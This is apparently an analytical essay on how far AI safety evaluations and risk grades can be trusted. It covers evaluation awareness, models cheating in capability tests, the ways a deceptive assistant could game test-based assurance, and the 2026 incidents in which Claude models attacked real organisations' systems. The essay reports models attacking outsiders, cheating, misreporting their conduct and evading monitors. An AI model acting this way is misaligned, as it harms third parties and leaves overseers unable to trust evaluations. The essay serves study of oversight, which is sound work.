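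Other experiments found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only 5 of 25 models noticeably changed how often they complied when they thought they were being observed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on open models' answers. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal awareness of being tested, misaligned actions became more likely in some cases. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect for the model and behaviour in question.

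#### Awareness can push results either way

After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether eight models would attack outsiders in 100 simulated hacking exercises (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did. The researchers say they can't confidently credit this apparent improvement in safety to better alignment. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models considered this much more often.

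A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may also behave worse than it would in reality, because it would expect nobody to get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. A developer could reasonably object to taking those attacks at face value, but it shouldn't dismiss them entirely, because in the real incident Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated.

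### Which claims survive a gap between tests and real use?

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for deciding how much of a safety claim to keep when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. The differential is the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like real use. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims a rate of at most 10% in deployment. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25% and the claim is false, even though the test seemed to support it.

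An average over both settings can't reveal the gap between them, because a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

How much survives depends on what the developer claimed:

| Claim | What survives |
|---|---|
| The model *can* do something, because it did it in a test | The claim stands for the tested conditions |
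| Failures stay below a limit, and tests provoke more failures than real use | The claim stands |
| Failures occur at about the measured rate | At most a rough range, or a limit in one direction |
| Failures stay below a limit, but tests suppress enough of them to hide a breach | Nothing about real use |
| Any claim for which nobody can estimate the gap | Undecided until someone measures it |

To estimate the gap, an auditor builds a realistic version of the test and asks independent raters to tell it apart from the original. The auditor then runs the same model on both versions, removing suspicious cues one at a time to see which change its behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues also want the auditor to set the acceptable limit beforehand and to report the model version, sample sizes and excluded cases.

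Vishwarupe and colleagues apply this to training that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to reduce scheming. Covert behaviour became rarer in tests but rose again when researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the training worked under test conditions, but the tests alone can't establish a lasting reduction in real use.

The framework is logically sound but hard to apply. The auditor needs a convincing imitation of real use, and for some tests, such as competitive benchmarks, there may be no real use to imitate. Measuring the gap also takes many trials when failures are rare. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in tests from 3 in 10,000 in realistic conditions, with 80% power, would take at least about 60,000 trials of each kind.

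### Models that cheat

A model can also distort a test by breaking its rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating attempted it. In the tests, models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule to reach the goal. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for the answer.

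*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the AI monitor that detected the cheating may have missed some. The models' own accounts were unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked about it.

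Successful cheating can make results falsely appear to contradict a claim that a model lacks a capability. Suppose a developer claims that its model solves at most 5% of a set of hacking tasks, or about 24 in 475 runs. If the model solves 24 honestly and finds the answers to another 16 online, counting all 40 as solved would contradict the claim, with a p-value of about 0.001. The model may be no better at hacking than the developer said, although its willingness to cheat might contradict a different claim.

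An evaluator can check for cheating by reading the transcripts of successful runs and by repeating those runs with the shortcut blocked. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. That depends on reviewers noticing the cheating, which will become harder if models get better at hiding it.

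### Could the test have come out otherwise?

When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in 2025, a critic complained that the system card might have looked the same if the models were deceptive and misaligned. The critic also suspected that Anthropic had run the same tests on successive versions during training until one passed most of them. A model chosen that way would pass whether or not it was safe.

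Such tests would not be severe in Mayo's sense, because they would be unlikely to expose a false claim. If an honest model passes 99% of the time and a deceptive one 95%, a pass favours honesty by only 1.04 to 1. Hundreds of similar tests add little if the deceptive model passes them all for the same reason.

Contributors to the card replied that they hadn't trained the model against their tests in this way, except on ordinary matters such as refusing harmful requests. They had also examined earlier versions, and thought a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up during development. They said the assessment was never meant as a safety case, and that their confidence rested partly on the model being too weak to deceive them consistently. That last argument is reasonable for a weak model, but it will stop applying as models improve.

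In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) work out when passing a test is informative. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. The company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and wants to plant security flaws. If a misaligned assistant simply planted a flaw in 1% of tasks, passing every test would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

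If a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real use, it will behave perfectly in every test, so a pass leaves the probability of misalignment at 50%. If it can't tell them apart at all, it has to sabotage tasks at the same rate in both. Its best rate is about 1 task in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. A pass then lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%, and a misaligned assistant that passes plants about 10 flaws instead of thousands.

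Partial awareness, where the assistant can only sometimes tell tests from real use, is harder to reason about. If real use sometimes contains an unmistakable sign, such as an event no tester could fake, the assistant's best strategy may be to behave well until it sees one, and then running more tests doesn't help. But if tests usually contain signs that they are tests, a task without those signs looks like real use, so the assistant may risk sabotage and get caught in one of the more realistic tests.

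Some evaluations can separate honest models from deceptive ones. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models did little better than chance at telling records of real coding work from AISI's imitations, so good behaviour in such tests is more informative. AISI still cautions that it might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident it won't be caught.

An evaluator can also measure how severe a test is by trying it on a model known to behave differently in tests than in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to write a certain kind of code annotation in tests but not in real use. When they altered its internal activity to make the situation seem more like real use, it wrote fewer of these annotations. If a safety test catches most models with a planted deception, passing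 it is some evidence that a model is not deceptive, though a deception that arose by itself in training might be harder to catch.

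## How have developers and reviewers responded to contrary evidence?

During 2026 Anthropic published a series of risk assessments that rated the chance of catastrophe in words, usually "very low" or "low". Outside reviewers, several incidents and a belated search of the company's own logs then provided evidence on whether those ratings were right. Anthropic publicly revised its ratings and explanations, which few developers have done, but it hadn't specified in advance in its published policy which results should lead to a revision.

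### What a few quiet weeks are worth

The series began in February with Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had judged that the model fell short of its threshold for dangerous research ability, but admitted on its policy page that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It wrote the report so that it wouldn't have to rely on those assessments alone.

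METR, which had access to an unredacted version, agreed in March that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It also thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR (2026) added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its capabilities.

Weeks without a major incident can reasonably count as evidence that a model is safe, but only weak evidence. If a dangerous model caused a major incident once every six months on average, it would still get through five weeks without one about 82% of the time. Five such weeks would therefore be only about 1.2 times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one.

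Even that assumes people notice incidents quickly. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems during a test in January, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. This happened in testing rather than public use, so it doesn't make METR's statement wrong. But if a serious incident can go unnoticed for seven months, five weeks without a known one give a reviewer very little evidence. A period without known incidents also supports a claim only if an incident would have counted against it. A reviewer who relies on such a period should therefore say beforehand which incidents would count against the claim and how long to wait.

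In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, and criticised the rigour of the argument and Anthropic's interpretation of its staff survey. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the conclusion rested mainly on that survey, which covered 16 staff. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to 17% of similar staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. Staff opinions of a model are also very different from a measurement of catastrophic risk.

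METR's objection gives readers less reason to be confident in the "very low" grade but doesn't contradict it, because a badly supported conclusion can still be true. A developer can answer this kind of criticism with better evidence and keep the same grade, which is harder to do after an incident.

### The same incidents, explained twice

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic started reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped running them the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

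In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", since it had based them only on what Claude wrote. It now saw two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the models disregarded or misread evidence that the systems were real, and the other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

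Much of the change came from better methods. Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, edited the evidence the models saw, and checked whether the models then acted differently. They also examined the models' internal activity, but this gave only weak evidence.

| Model | July explanation | September reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that the internet was real, then talked itself out of it | Mostly carried on even when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
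| Internal research model | Stopped once it realised its target was real | Kept attacking in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real system but continued | Assumed it was allowed to attack, and did so much less often when given clues that it wasn't |

In July, Anthropic gave the fact that its internal research model stopped as one reason for "cautious optimism", though it also warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. One run can show little, because a model that carries on 80% of the time will still stop in one run out of five.

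The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, without the events leading up to it. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the evidence came from a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident, so the evidence alone probably doesn't explain the mistake.

The September account is consistent with parts of the July one. Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did, and it doesn't regard the behavior as a new kind of misalignment. But a regulator who read only the July post could have concluded that fixing the network would solve the problem, and the later experiments are strong evidence against that.

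Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published between the two accounts, describes an experiment on one possible cause. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that it could win by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that badly designed training can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't show that such training caused the real incidents. The September investigation found no single root cause.

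METR agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. METR appears not to have published its findings as of early December 2026, so Anthropic's own account of its models is still the fullest available.

### Did the incidents contradict "very low"?

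Strictly, these incidents did not contradict the grade, because it described the risk of a catastrophe and none of them was one. Anthropic had also never published a rate at which its models would enter real systems during tests, so there was no number to check the incidents against.

Such a number would have made a test possible, though the result would have depended on whether the evaluator counted runs or incidents. Suppose Anthropic had claimed that this would happen in at most 1 of every 100,000 test runs. Its July search covered 141,006 runs and found 6 in which it had happened. Under the claim, the expected number would be at most about 1.4, which gives a p-value of 0.003. However, four of the six runs came from the same exercise and affected the same organisation. Counting three incidents instead of six runs gives a p-value of 0.17, which would not contradict the claim.

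The number of trials is also doubtful. The 141,006 runs were those in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access. If only a small share had a working connection, the failure rate among those runs was far higher than 6 in 141,006.

The incidents were much more damaging to the assumptions behind the grade. One assumption was that testing before release would reveal serious misalignment, and Anthropic acknowledges that its tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to in about 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated,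 so Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world.

Another assumption was that Anthropic would notice such incidents. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and said they saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The July search missed the January incident, which staff found only while gathering transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found all four incidents again and no others as severe, which is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's past tests.

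Detection remains a weak point. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably block this behaviour, but a different set it tried, which read a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had wrongly concluded that everything was simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. If a monitor can repeat the model's mistake, its failure to flag a problem isn't independent evidence that nothing went wrong.

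### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk grades had already caused some confusion. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its safety report on Mythos 5, which gave the alignment risk as "low" while the body gave it as "very low". This was a drafting error and not a change of view, but outside readers had no measurement to check either grade against. In April, Anthropic had also corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, three days after publication, to clarify that attack testing had covered only one key component of its monitoring system.

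Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" in its Risk Report of 14 August. It gave the same reason for the change in its later safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, citing "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the August report as adding that Anthropic's arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

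The incidents were new evidence about how far to trust the argument, so it was consistent to keep the argument and drop its conclusion. The Next Web, however, describes the change as reflecting uncertainty, not new evidence. Bishop and colleagues showed that, for claims of extreme safety, the upper bound on the risk comes almost entirely from doubt about the argument. If that doubt grows from 1% to 5%, the bound rises nearly fivefold, even though the argument hasn't changed.

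Anthropic didn't quantify its uncertainty, so outsiders can't tell whether a change of one grade was the right size. The Next Web reports that senior staff argued both ways, a detail that comes from a review of the report by Mythos 5, which Anthropic commissioned and published. The review describes one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Publishing that was brave, but a model's review of an assessment of its own safety is no substitute for an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had the power to request an external review of the August report but hadn't used it.

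In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, the blogger thezvi agrees with the move to "low", because Anthropic's whole way of modelling the risk might be wrong. He is less convinced by Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic argues that each is unlikely and treats the list as sufficient. He replies that arguments against eight dangers identified in advance provide little evidence about others, unless the eight were a fair sample of dangers that nobody had prepared for.

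#### The filters that were off

The August report also revealed a gap in Anthropic's protection against biological weapons. The company uses classifiers, automatic filters that block dangerous answers. According to The Next Web, from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Around 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so nobody was reviewing this traffic.

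Anthropic later had a Claude model scan what people had written during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from deliberate attack testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the attack tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because they read only 30 of the attack tests, up to 9% of that group could still be misuse. A larger uncertainty is how many harmful conversations the scan missed, since the reported figures don't include its sensitivity.

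This case is much easier to assess than the misalignment grade, because a factual premise turned out to be false. Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It therefore raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", even though it had found no harm. It also concluded that other unknown problems of the same kind were now more likely. That inference seems right, because a safeguard that was off for eleven months without anyone noticing is evidence about how well the company knows its other safeguards.

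### When must a developer look again?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of judging that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

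Both situations concern new models, so an incident involving an old model doesn't by itself require a new analysis, and neither does the discovery that a safeguard was off. The policy also requires each Risk Report to review changes in safeguards and certain past decisions, but it doesn't require Anthropic to check whether later evidence supported its earlier grades.

The policy gives one fairly precise number, a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as crossed if that happens and automation is a plausible cause. If computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean roughly an 81-fold improvement in a year. But the policy sets no error rate for this decision, which Anthropic makes itself.

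The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a duty to respond to contrary evidence. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the July 2025 version, a signatory must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one, and developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations. The cybersecurity incidents seem to fit both descriptions.

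California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. Developers choose any criteria that trigger an update and must describe them in the framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the reporting rule doesn't require them to redo the risk assessment.

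Neither text defines a statistical trigger, such as a number of failures, a p-value or a likelihood ratio. A developer could include one in its SB 53 framework but would then have to comply with it, so the law may encourage vague criteria. Anthropic says it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

### Should a fixed rule or judgement decide?

The main argument for fixed rules is that a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a particular case shouldn't count. thezvi therefore wants developers to honour thresholds even when they think a case is an exception. He would let a company loosen its rules on good evidence, but thinks the bar should be much higher than it is now, especially when a decision is pending.

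Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop them. In May, the company revised it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give significant help to relevant groups but didn't meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the threat better, and it may be right. But under the old wording, the same finding would have raised the question of whether its models had already met the threshold.

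The argument for relying on judgement is that nobody knows enough to write good rules. Anthropic's policy says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. It therefore asks for strong arguments instead of fixed tests, and acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. The events of 2026 give this position some support. People investigating found the unfiltered contractor traffic, which a rule that counted failures in known categories would have missed. They also found that Anthropic's July explanation relied too heavily on what its models wrote, which no calculation would have shown.

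Developers can also act faster on judgement than on a statistical test. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, and later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Waiting for a statistically significant result first would have been unreasonable.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. A fixed rule works well for deciding when a developer must reopen an assessment, while judgement works better for deciding what the new assessment should conclude. Reopening an assessment needlessly takes some staff time, so the rule can be very sensitive and needn't involve statistics. For example, a developer could promise to publish a new analysis within 30 days if a model takes unauthorised action against a real outsider, or if staff discover that a safeguard named in the assessment was off. Where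 failures are common enough to count, the rule could use a registered limit and a sequential test that remains valid when results are checked repeatedly. Developers can set numbers in advance, as OpenAI did when it preregistered forecasts, though it didn't tie them to any required action.

Withdrawing a model or raising its risk grade has more serious consequences, and a rule that triggered either step automatically could easily do harm. An incident might come from a broken test, a model version nobody uses, or a cluster of related runs that looks like many separate failures. The developer should still have to explain its decision in writing, and someone outside the company should be able to challenge it.

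A rule of this kind works only if somebody finds the incidents. Nobody knew about the January incident until August, so the rule would have done nothing about it before then. The developer therefore also has to commit to searching on a schedule and to testing those searches with planted examples. Anthropic's July search, which uncovered the first three incidents, began because a competitor had disclosed an incident of its own.
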